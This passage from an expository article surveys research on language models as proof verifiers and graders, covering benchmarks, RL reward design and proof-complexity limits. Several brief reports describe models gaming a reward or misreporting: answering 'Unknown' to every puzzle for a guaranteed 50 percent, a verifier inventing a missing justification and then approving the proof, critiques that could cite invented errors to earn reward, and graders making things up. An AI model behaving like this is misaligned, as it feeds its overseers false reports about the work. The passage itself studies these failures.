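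The failure of the rule-based rewards is the most surprising, because comparing a price with its true value leaves little room for scoring errors. These rewards may have failed because the puzzles contain irrelevant relations, so a model can calculate many correct prices without getting closer to the one the puzzle asks for. The models were also small, and the puzzles were hard for them. With outcome rewards alone, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which gave them a score of exactly 50 percent.

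Adding a correct solution to each group of attempts worked much better. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the price puzzles to 99.3 percent, and the other two models reached 60.6 and 65.7 percent. The researchers had a solution to each puzzle because they had generated the puzzles themselves.

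## Can a step be checked for correctness when no solution is known?

A step can in principle be checked for correctness when no solution is known. The check requires knowing what the step claims, which earlier statements it relies on and which theorems it uses, and none of this depends on whether anyone can finish the proof. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later reported an error. In one of them, the proof of a lemma overlooked one of the two equations that define a set. The author no longer knows whether the paper's main result is true, but the step is wrong either way.

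Language models are less reliable at such checks than this suggests. They accept wrong steps that look plausible and reject correct steps that leave something unstated.

### What a checker needs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, calls a step valid if its claim follows from statements already in force in the proof, results from outside it, and routine background such as arithmetic. In the primes proof, the step "No prime on the list divides N", with N = 4P − 1, needs the following:

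- from the proof: P is the product of the listed primes, and N = 4P − 1
- from outside: a number that divides two numbers also divides their difference
- background: 4P − N = 1, and no prime divides 1

The check would go the same way if the rest of the proof were missing.

A statement in a proof can be used only within its scope. If a proof treats even and odd numbers separately, the assumption that n is even no longer applies once the even case ends, and neither does anything that depended on it. A checker therefore has to know both the earlier steps and which assumptions still apply at each step.

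Barkallah and colleagues have a language model rewrite a proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming the conclusions of any other modules that module relies on. If every module passes and no modules rely on one another in a circle, the final conclusion follows. If lemma A relies on lemma B and B relies on A, both can pass a local check although neither has been proved.

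They also prove that when the modules are short and not deeply nested, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This helps because language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. In an attempted solution to an olympiad problem, for example, an early proposition showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. Much later, the proof treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but not the stronger claim. With the two statements side by side, the model detected the difference.

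### Where local checking breaks down

Written proofs leave things out, so a checker has to decide whether each gap is harmless. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation holds at one point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. (x² and 2x − 1 are equal at x = 1, but they are different polynomials.) Human annotators marked the step wrong, but a 36-billion-parameter language model accepted it without mentioning the gap.

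A model checking a proof sometimes fills in a missing step itself. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier invented the central justification a proof lacked, then accepted the proof as if its writer had supplied it. They based a test on this behavior, asking the model to repair the proof and to reject the proof if it needed specific changes.

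Convention partly determines how much a writer may leave out, so even careful judges can disagree about a step with a gap. They can also disagree about what the words mean. One First Proof problem concerns a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists in that area assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, but the general definition doesn't require this. Sun's verifier did not make that assumption and rejected a proof that experts had accepted. It also rejected two correct proofs of another problem because they divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow these entries to be zero, but in practice experts assume they are positive. In both cases the objection was right about the text as written, but a human reader would have known what the writer meant.

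A proof may also cite a theorem that doesn't exist. Another attempt at the Lie group problem computed the same quantity in two ways, obtained 0 and ±1, and declared a contradiction. The 0 depended on a supposed general rule that when one space covers another k times, its compactly supported Euler characteristic is k times the other's. Every inference from the rule was sound, but the rule isn't true in general. It holds for spaces built from finitely many cells, because the covering space has k copies of each cell, but the proof applied it to an infinite space, where it can fail.

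A checker can guard against invented theorems by requiring evidence for each outside result a proof uses. Sun's verifier keeps a ledger of these results, and each entry must give the exact statement used, a proof or precise source, and the reason it applies. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. A proof that cites a paper can't get full marks unless it also proves the cited result. This is reasonable for olympiad problems, but most research papers would fail it.

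Under either rule, ideas that are new to the checker remain hard to judge. All three of the simpler verifiers that Sun tried accepted the false covering rule in every trial. Sun notes that explicit counterexamples are scarce online and that the model had not learned one. A true but unfamiliar lemma is just as hard to confirm. Sun's verifier can leave such a step "open" instead of marking it "verified" or "flawed", but if it makes no progress in five further rounds, it rejects the whole proof. On an unsolved problem, "open" is worth keeping separate from "flawed", because an open step may contain the new idea that the problem needs.

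### Labelling the steps after a mistake

In a two-line example from the Hard2Verify annotation guide, step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 is correct if judged on its own, because 3 + 5 = 8, but it is wrong under Hard2Verify's strict rule because it relies on step 1.

The strict rule doesn't condemn everything after a mistake, as Jia and colleagues do when they label whole prefixes. Consider the flawed primes proof, which claims that no listed prime divides N = 4P + 3. Suppose it continues with these two steps:

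1. N leaves remainder 3, so at least one of its prime factors does too.
2. That prime factor is missing from the list.

Step 1 is correct under both rules because it doesn't use the false claim. Step 2 uses the claim, so it is correct under the local rule but wrong under the strict one.

Local labels carry more information than strict ones. The strict labels can be worked out from the local ones and a record of what each step relies on, since a step is strictly correct only if it and everything it relies on are locally correct. The local labels can't be worked out from the strict ones, because a step labeled strictly "wrong" may contain a new mistake or may follow soundly from an earlier one. Someone trying to repair the primes proof would want to know which, because step 2 needs no change once 3 is left out of the product.

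The strict rule suits competition marking, where a proof earns full marks only if all of it is correct. It also means nobody can label a step correctly by looking at that step alone. Barkallah and colleagues gave a model each Hard2Verify step with only the problem statement, and the model judged the steps less accurately than when it had the full solution, partly because it couldn't recognise errors carried over from earlier steps.

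If a proof leaves out a case, there is no faulty line to mark, so Hard2Verify's annotators mark the conclusion wrong. A proof of the wrong theorem can also consist entirely of valid steps, so Barkallah and colleagues separately check that the theorem proved is the one assigned.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues tested how well verifiers apply the strict rule to difficult proofs. They took 80 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the Putnam competition for undergraduates and eight other sources, and collected 200 proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators who had the official solutions labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. On average, a proof took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The verifiers saw only the problem and the proof.

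In the table, a missed error is a wrong step that the verifier accepted, and a false alarm is a correct step that it rejected. Both figures are percentages.

| Verifier | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9 | 1.6 |

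The weakest verifiers raised few false alarms because they approved almost everything. The Qwen verifier was among the best at finding the first error on ProcessBench, where it scored 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on the same task on Hard2Verify.

GPT-5 missed 21.3 percent of the wrong steps but accepted only 6.3 percent of the flawed proofs, about 10 of 158. The second rate is lower because a flawed proof contains nearly five wrong steps on average under the strict rule, and catching any one of them is enough to reject it. But a false alarm on any step is also enough to reject a correct proof, and GPT-5 rejected 14.3 percent of the correct proofs, or 6 of 42.

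Pandit and colleagues also report that models are better at verifying their own solutions than at writing correct ones. They compared the share of steps a model judged correctly with the share it had written correctly. This test is easy to pass because approving every step would make the two shares equal, so a model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

### Does a reference solution help?

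The annotators had official solutions, which may have given them an advantage over the verifiers. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, tested this by asking eight models to judge 292 competition proofs with and without a correct solution for comparison. Access to a solution changed accuracy by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5 scored 89.3 percent without the solution and 89.0 percent with it, and one of the weakest models gained the most.

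This fits the idea that checking a proof mostly means examining its own steps. A solution that takes another route may not help much, since a mistake in one argument needn't have a counterpart in the other. However, many of the problems were public, and if the models had already learned the solutions in training, supplying them would also make little difference. The experiment can't rule this out, and it doesn't cover research problems, where a reference might explain unfamiliar ideas or conventions.

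Human labels aren't perfect either. The judges for the corpus were former IMO participants or had reached the last stages of selection, and they had official solutions when these were available. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time. So a verifier that disagrees with a single judge's label on 1 proof in 20 may already be as accurate as the labels can show.

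### Can small models check proofs?

Naik and colleagues compared two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models as verifiers of human-graded proofs of olympiad-level problems. The models saw no reference solutions or marking schemes, but the human graders were working on solved competition problems, and one of the three datasets, IMO-GradingBench, includes a correct proof and a marking scheme for each problem. Only proofs with full marks counted as correct, so a model missed an error if it accepted a proof that had lost a single point for a minor flaw.

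The smaller models did worse than the leading models mainly because they missed more errors. On average, their miss rate on flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, but their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. They were also less consistent when they judged the same proof several times.

To test whether the smaller models could detect the errors at all, the researchers had another AI system write prompts that look for different kinds of mistake. GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs when using twelve prompts together, but only 108 with the strictest single prompt. A language model had already located these errors using the correct proofs, so the researchers could check whether the verifier had found the right one. This check wouldn't be possible on an unsolved problem.

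The prompts that found the most errors also raised many false alarms. Naik and colleagues therefore built a more balanced set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least 8. With this set, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14 percent of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench and rejected 14 percent of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 missed only 5 percent of the flawed proofs, but no verifier in the comparison rejected a smaller share of correct proofs than GPT-OSS-120B. These figures may slightly overstate GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, because the researchers had used 200 of the 1,000 test proofs to tune the checks.

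When one prompt demanded strict step-by-step grading, most models accepted hardly any flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading so closely may overlook a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

### Research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues tested their modular method on Hard2Verify and on two new collections of research proofs. Their verifiers had no reference solutions. For comparison, they gave the same model the whole proof at once. Both methods combined several runs by keeping every objection from each run.

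On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods missed only about 10 percent of the wrong steps. The modular method's main benefit there was that it wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps per proof.

Errors were much harder to find in the 100 papers with author-reported errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the 109 known errors, although the modular method missed fewer. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these objections may have been right, because authors report only the errors they know about. The labels came from the authors' revision notes and didn't require a reference solution, as the paper with the overlooked equation shows.

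The other collection was drawn from attempts at problems from First Proof's second round. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each attempt, and the contributors who set the problems had solutions. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees broadly agreed, containing 24 errors in total. They used the stronger GPT-5.5 and let it search the web, except for First Proof's own site. In a single run, the modular method missed 34 percent of the errors, and 23 percent of its objections were false alarms. The comparison method missed 46 percent of the errors, and 24 percent of its objections were false alarms. These false alarm figures are shares of all objections, so they aren't comparable with those for Hard2Verify, which are shares of correct steps.

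Sun's test used 21 proofs from First Proof's first round, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Experts had assessed most of them, and the contributors again had solutions to the problems. Sun's verifier had no solutions in the main runs, but it could search the web, so Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the verifier had come across First Proof material. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Invalid proofs missed, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 |
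|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's verifier | 0 | 3 |

Sun's verifier missed no invalid proofs, but it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the simpler sentence-by-sentence method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reading in small pieces. Keeping a ledger of theorems removed one missed error but added one false alarm, which may be a good trade for someone about to build on a proof. Twenty-one proofs are too few to settle this, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all of them correctly when simply asked to look for flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training.

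The verifier sometimes reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In another test of the proof with the false covering rule, Sun added the missing assumption about linear groups and ran the verifier ten times. It rejected the proof nine times, but its stated reason was that the rule contradicted earlier statements, which is not a flaw in a proof by contradiction. When Sun added the same assumption to the valid proof of that problem, along with a sketch of the reference solution, the verifier accepted it. Sun added both at once, so the test doesn't show which of them the verifier needed.

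### Checking the criticism

A verifier that searches hard for errors will also report some that don't exist, so it helps to check its objections. Sun's verifier re-examines every alleged flaw before rejecting a proof, and so does the sentence-by-sentence method. This may be why close reading didn't produce as many false alarms as Naik and colleagues saw with their strict prompt. Barkallah and colleagues pass all objections to a final model that compares them with the original proof. When they told that model to accept every objection, the modular method did worse than reading the whole proof at once.

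Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, built such a check into the training of a verifier that needs no reference solution. Experts scored model-written proofs of contest problems as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to write a critique and predict the score, and its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

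This reward doesn't depend on the critique's content. If a proof deserves 0 because of a false lemma, a verifier can invent an error somewhere else, predict 0 and earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade some critiques too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a critique with an invented error no longer earned the full reward. The critiques' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also used in training, some of the increase may come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

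Confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used this difference to label new proofs automatically. A verifier writes many critiques of a proof, and a meta-verifier checks each one that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1, the top score. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

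They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and checks its own work. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it kept revising until a proof passed 64 separate checks or it reached the limit on rounds. Experts graded the final proofs, and the ones that completely solved a problem had passed all 64 checks.

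Repeating a check works well if each run has some chance of finding the error. If one check finds it 10 percent of the time, 64 independent checks will all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But repetition doesn't help with an error the model can't recognise. On the First Proof attempts, Barkallah and colleagues reported that extra runs of the whole-proof method found almost no further errors, and extra runs of the modular method raised the share of errors found only from 66 to 71 percent. Passing 64 checks is therefore stronger evidence on a contest problem, where the model can recognise the usual methods and mistakes, than on a problem that needs new mathematics.

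### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean can check whether a step is valid once someone has translated it into formal language. The translator can state the step as a separate lemma, with the earlier statements it needs as assumptions, so the step can be checked even if the rest of the proof is missing. The translation can be slow. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formalizing research could take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. According to the theorem about primes, for every number n, some prime larger than n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. If the translator leaves out "larger than n", the prime 3 satisfies the statement for every n, and Lean will accept the proof. Lean doesn't assess whether a valid step is useful either, so it accepts "P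 is odd" as readily as the step that introduces N = 4P − 1.

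## Why is progress harder to judge than correctness when no solution is known?

A judge can check whether a step is correct using only the proof written so far, but judging how much progress it makes also requires knowing something about the rest of the proof, which nobody has written for an unsolved problem. Rollouts can't supply this information if they all fail, and no program can work out in general how far away a proof is. Progress also depends on who continues from the step. Language models show the same gap when they grade olympiad proofs without a reference solution. They recognise complete proofs fairly well but can't reliably tell some progress from none.

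### Zero minus zero

If every rollout fails both before and after a step, the step's estimated progress is 0 − 0 = 0, whether the step was helpful, useless or harmful.

A run of failures doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. *Missing data as data*, an article on what missing reports can reveal, describes Hanley and Lippman-Hand's rule that if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. Setlur and colleagues picked out their hardest problems by 256 failed attempts, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/256, or about 1.2 percent. A solver with that chance of success would fail 256 times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

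Large differences between prefixes can therefore go unseen. Suppose a step raises a solver's chance of success tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. With 256 rollouts from before the step and 256 from after it, all 512 would fail about 75 percent of the time. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Reliably distinguishing 0.1 from 0.2 percent takes more than 20,000 rollouts from each prefix. At $300 per attempt, the budget in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of Erdős problems, 20,000 attempts would cost $6 million.

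Tiny chances of success seem to be common. On any single problem, the probability that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the average share of a benchmark's problems still unsolved after k attempts often falls much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens only if the benchmark has enough problems with success rates near zero. If b is 0.3, for example, problems with a success rate below 0.1 percent are half as common as those with a rate below 1 percent. If success rates were spread evenly, the harder problems would be a tenth as common.

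All this assumes that someone can recognise a successful rollout. If nobody knows the answer and there is no reliable verifier, 40 of the 256 rollouts might be right, but the judge would not know how many were.

### Training from zero

The same zeros stall reinforcement learning. GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at a problem, gives each attempt the advantage

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation + a small constant)

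If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls such problems "zero-hit". *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of these problems across saved versions of models during training and found that it had a correlation of −0.86 with performance. That doesn't show how much the wasted attempts reduce performance, because a weaker model will fail on more problems anyway.

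Partial rewards can distinguish between failed attempts. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) rewards a model for each subtask it completes. If failed attempts complete zero, one or two subtasks with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, all eight failures in a group will earn the same reward only 0.4 percent of the time (0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸). But this method requires knowing which subtasks lead to the goal, which nobody knows when the problem is unsolved.

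Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether progress rewards can raise a model's success rate above zero without such help. Their task uses a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes. The model sees a list of connections and has to write the path from the centre to a given tip. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored zero before training. It still scored zero after training with outcome rewards alone, with Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards, and with each of two other methods meant to help when successes are rare. On a smaller graph, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, all four methods worked.

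The progress rewards failed at first because the prover never succeeded either, so its advantages were 0 − 0. Prakash and Buvanesh then built provers from two models that already solved the large graph about 65 and 85 percent of the time. With these provers, 50 to 60 percent of the steps had non-zero advantages, but the model still didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

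Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that these provers were too poorly aligned with the model being trained. The provers may also have been too strong. Each was a best-of-4 version of its model. If each attempt succeeds 65 percent of the time, at least one of four will succeed 98 percent of the time, and a good step can raise that rate only slightly. In either case, a nonzero signal can still be useless. The model did learn the task when the training set also included smaller graphs of the right kind.

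### A solver that gains nothing from a correct deduction

The quantity being measured depends on the solver, so better measurement would not settle the matter. For formal proofs, a solver could go through every possible text in order of length and run a proof checker on each. With unlimited time, it would find a proof whenever one exists, so its chance of success is 1 if the theorem has a proof and 0 if it doesn't.

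Adding a correct deduction to the prefix can't change whether the theorem has a proof. Any earlier proof still works, and any proof that uses the new fact could include the fact's derivation instead. The deduction's advantage for this solver is therefore exactly zero. In the primes proof, this is true of both "P is odd" and the step that introduces N = 4P − 1 and shows that no listed prime divides it. For a best-of-K prover, the advantage approaches zero as K grows, provided that the base policy has some chance of success.

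Once the solver has limits, a step can again make progress. Suppose the solver writes with 50 symbols and has time to check a trillion texts, which covers every text of up to seven symbols. (Real proofs are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the shortest remaining proof has nine symbols, the solver fails. A lemma that shortens the remaining proof to seven symbols raises the solver's chance of success from 0 to 1. A solver with 2,000 times the budget would have succeeded without the lemma, so the lemma makes no progress for that solver.

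Two judges could thus give the lemma scores of 1 and 0 without either making a mistake, which can't happen with validity. On an open problem it is also unclear which solver to use. The natural choice is whoever will work on the problem next, but mathematicians and AI systems keep getting better, and next year's solvers may not need a lemma that this year's do.

A limited solver can even lose ground after a correct deduction, if it spends its remaining time on consequences that lead nowhere.

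### Correct reductions to false goals

A writer can also work backwards and replace the goal with a statement that implies it. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and the writer continues, "It suffices to show that n² and n are both even." The implication is correct, since the sum of two even numbers is even. But the new goal is false, because n could be 1. If the ideal solver now has to prove the new goal, its chance of success drops from 1 to 0, so a correct step can make negative progress even for a solver with unlimited time.

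A better replacement is "It suffices to show that n² and n are both even or both odd." This is equivalent to the original goal, and it's true because an integer is even exactly when its square is even.

Proof software has to deal with this difference. Users of Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, mainly reason backwards from a goal to subgoals, and its automatic tools distinguish safe rules from unsafe ones. Paulson's notes in *Provers/classical.ML* call a rule "safe" only if its premises and conclusion are logically equivalent, so that a program can apply it blindly. Splitting the goal "A and B" into A and B is safe. Replacing "A or B" with A is unsafe, because A may be false while B is true.

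Ruling out unsafe replacements would also rule out some useful steps, because a stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove, and choosing the right one may be the main idea of a proof. Whether a replacement was a good idea depends on whether the new goal is true. In the example, testing n = 1 settles that. On an open problem, the new goal may be as hard to settle as the old one. A solver that is free to abandon the new goal loses only time, but a judge still has to find out whether that goal is true to know whether the step helped.

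### Computing the distance to a proof

One could define progress without mentioning a solver, as the amount by which a step shortens the shortest remaining proof. This definition would rightly give "P is odd" little or no credit and N = 4P − 1 a good deal. The main difficulty is computing that amount, but it also depends on the formal system, and a short proof may still be hard to find.

Checking a formal proof is mechanical. In propositional logic, which builds statements from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", a proof system is by definition an algorithm that takes a formula and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the pair in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The algorithm must accept some proof of a formula exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. *P ≠ NP, propositional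 proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* traces this definition to Cook and Reckhow in 1973.

Finding out whether a proof exists can be much harder. Predicate logic adds "for all" and "there exists", and proving theorems in it is undecidable, as Isabelle's *The Classical Reasoner* notes. This means no program can correctly report, for every statement, whether it has a proof. The solver that goes through all texts will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, it runs forever, and someone who sees only that it hasn't finished can't tell whether a proof exists. The ideal solver's chance of success is always 0 or 1, but no program can work out which for every problem.

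In propositional logic, a program can always settle whether a formula has a proof by trying every combination of true and false, though this may take extremely long. Finding the length of the shortest proof is harder. *Minimum Propositional Proof Length is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* (Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues, 2000) showed that no fast algorithm can reliably estimate this length, even roughly, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think it's false, but nobody has proved that.) If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 2 to the power (log n)^(1−o(1)) of the shortest length, where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. This factor eventually exceeds any constant, so no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 10, or even 1,000. The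 result holds for almost all natural proof systems, whether length is counted in symbols or steps.

Their argument starts with a circuit of AND and OR gates, from which they build a formula whose proof must show that the circuit's output is on. The proof can switch on any input by deriving it, which takes m lines. If the circuit is (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, deriving x₃ is enough, and the shortest proof has a little over m lines. Deriving x₁ and x₂ instead takes about twice as many. Deriving x₁ is a correct step, but it is wasted if the proof goes on to use x₃. In a large circuit, it is NP-hard even to approximate the size of the smallest set of inputs that turns the output on, so it is equally hard to approximate the length of the shortest proof.

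These formulas belong to a simple class, called Horn formulas, for which a computer can find some proof quickly. Checking each step is also easy, but judging progress is hard because it requires telling which correct steps a short proof needs.

Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved a stronger result for one proof system, Resolution, on which most modern satisfiability solvers rely. These solvers look for values of the variables that make a formula true. A Resolution proof shows that no such values exist, using only the rule that "A or p" and "B or not p" together imply "A or B".

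Atserias and Müller show how to turn a formula F into a new formula of size r. If some choice of values makes F true, the new formula has a Resolution proof of roughly r lines. If none does, every proof has more than roughly 2 to the power √r lines. For r = 10,000, ignoring small corrections, that is 10,000 lines compared with about 10³⁰. An algorithm that could quickly tell the two cases apart would also decide whether F can be true, which is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can always tell problems with short proofs from problems whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write. *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard* (2020) extends this work to a proof system based on linear inequalities.

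These worst-case results all rule out a fast method that is right about every formula, and their proofs rely on formulas built to be difficult. Estimates could still be good on the problems people work on. Mertz, Pitassi and Wei, in *Short proofs are hard to find*, remark that the formulas in practical applications often have fairly short proofs, and Atserias and Müller list search algorithms for Resolution that do much better than brute force. Researchers have also built useful automatic provers for predicate logic, even though it is undecidable.

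A mathematician's sense that a proof is close may be well founded, but it is much harder to confirm than the validity of a step. Someone who doubts that a formal step is valid can run a checker, whereas there is no comparable test for the claim that a step has halved the remaining work.

### Grading unfinished proofs

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model judges progress with and without a known solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs from 0 (no progress) to 7 (perfect), and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. One set of proofs came from MathArena, a site that publishes models' attempts at recent olympiads. The researchers started with 385 attempts by twelve models but kept only about one in seven of those that had scored zero. The other set had 90 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself at problems from the IMO Shortlist, the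 pool of candidate problems for the olympiad.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts 16 times as much as a grade one point off.

Given only the problem and the attempt, the model separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it graded the incomplete ones badly. It almost never gave a grade below 3, even to attempts with no progress, and no cut-off on its grades reliably separated attempts with some progress from those with none. On MathArena, 32 percent of its grades were within one point of the human grade. Giving every attempt the most common grade would have put 56 percent within one point.

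The researchers then collected solutions from an online forum. For each attempt, the model picked out the group of solutions most similar to the attempt, identified their main ideas, divided the seven points among those ideas, and graded the attempt by the resulting rubric. In the "difficulty" version, steps that are harder to think of earn more points. In the "milestone" version, an attempt earns points for proving the same intermediate statements as the reference, or equivalent ones.

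| What the grader had | Agreement, MathArena | Average error in points, MathArena | Agreement, IMO Shortlist | Average error in points, IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and attempt only | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference solution | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| Reference and plain rubric | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Reference and difficulty rubric | 0.72 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
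| Reference and milestone rubric | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

With a rubric, the grader could also distinguish attempts that made little or no progress from the rest. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because averaging several grades from the simple method didn't consistently help.

These results differ sharply from those for correctness. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked models only whether a proof was correct, adding a reference solution changed their accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the argument about solvers. A grader may be able to solve a problem its own way without knowing how to finish it by the route an attempt has taken. In that case, it can't tell how far the attempt has got.

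A reference alone raised agreement on MathArena only from 0.36 to 0.42, and most of the improvement came from adding the rubric. Since every rubric was made from a reference, the experiment can't show how much a rubric would help without one. The milestone rubric also measures progress along known routes. If the human graders had the same routes in mind, that alone would raise agreement, and both the rubric and the graders might give a low score to a promising start on an unknown route.

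### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found a much smaller benefit. The researchers made 48 flawed proofs by taking correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planting errors meant to lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the flawed proofs, and their agreement was 0.76 on the same kappa measure.

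Fourteen models then graded the proofs in two settings. In the "blind" setting, they saw only the problem and the proof, and no model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53. In the "full" setting, they also saw the reference solution and marking scheme. Average agreement rose by only 0.06, and every model stayed below 0.70. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

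The study confirms that models grade poorly without references, but it casts doubt on how much references help. Its results may differ from RefGrader's partly because RefGrader's model worked through the reference in several stages, while these models received everything at once. The proofs also differed. A proof with a planted error contains most of a finished argument, so grading it mostly means finding the flaw and deciding how many points to deduct. That is closer to judging correctness than to judging an early attempt with one good idea, and references seem to matter less for correctness. However, each flawed proof started as the reference solution, so comparing the two should have made the changes fairly easy to spot. The exact figures are also uncertain because the study used only 48 proofs of six problems.

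Models can also be too generous when they have a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues give detailed results for four models in the full setting. When grading each proof once, three of the four gave an average of 1.3 to 2.3 points too many. To improve on this, the researchers had a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the competing arguments were. Agreement rose for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro's rising from 0.45 to 0.63. But the method compares each argument with the reference solution, so it can't be used in the blind setting.

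Training helped mainly when a reference was available. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen models on artificially flawed proofs, with examples from both settings. In the full setting, the 9-billion-parameter model's agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 0.36 to 0.47. In the blind setting, the models reached only 0.07 and 0.06, respectively, hardly better than chance, though their errors became smaller. Both models graded without a separate reasoning phase, so stronger graders might gain more from the same training.

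Both studies used solved problems, so even a grader without a reference solution might have known or found a solution. A grader couldn't do either for an unsolved problem, and nobody could write a marking scheme from a reference solution, as is usually done. Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good scheme without one as an open problem.

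## What can stand in for a known solution when progress is estimated?

When nobody knows a solution, a judge can estimate progress by whether an attempt helps a solver with related problems, resembles past proofs that were nearly complete, is rated highly by a language model, beats a record, or settles part of the problem. Records and proved partial results are the most reliable of these signs because a judge can check them exactly. But they exist for only some problems, and they rarely show how much work is left.

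### Related problems with known answers

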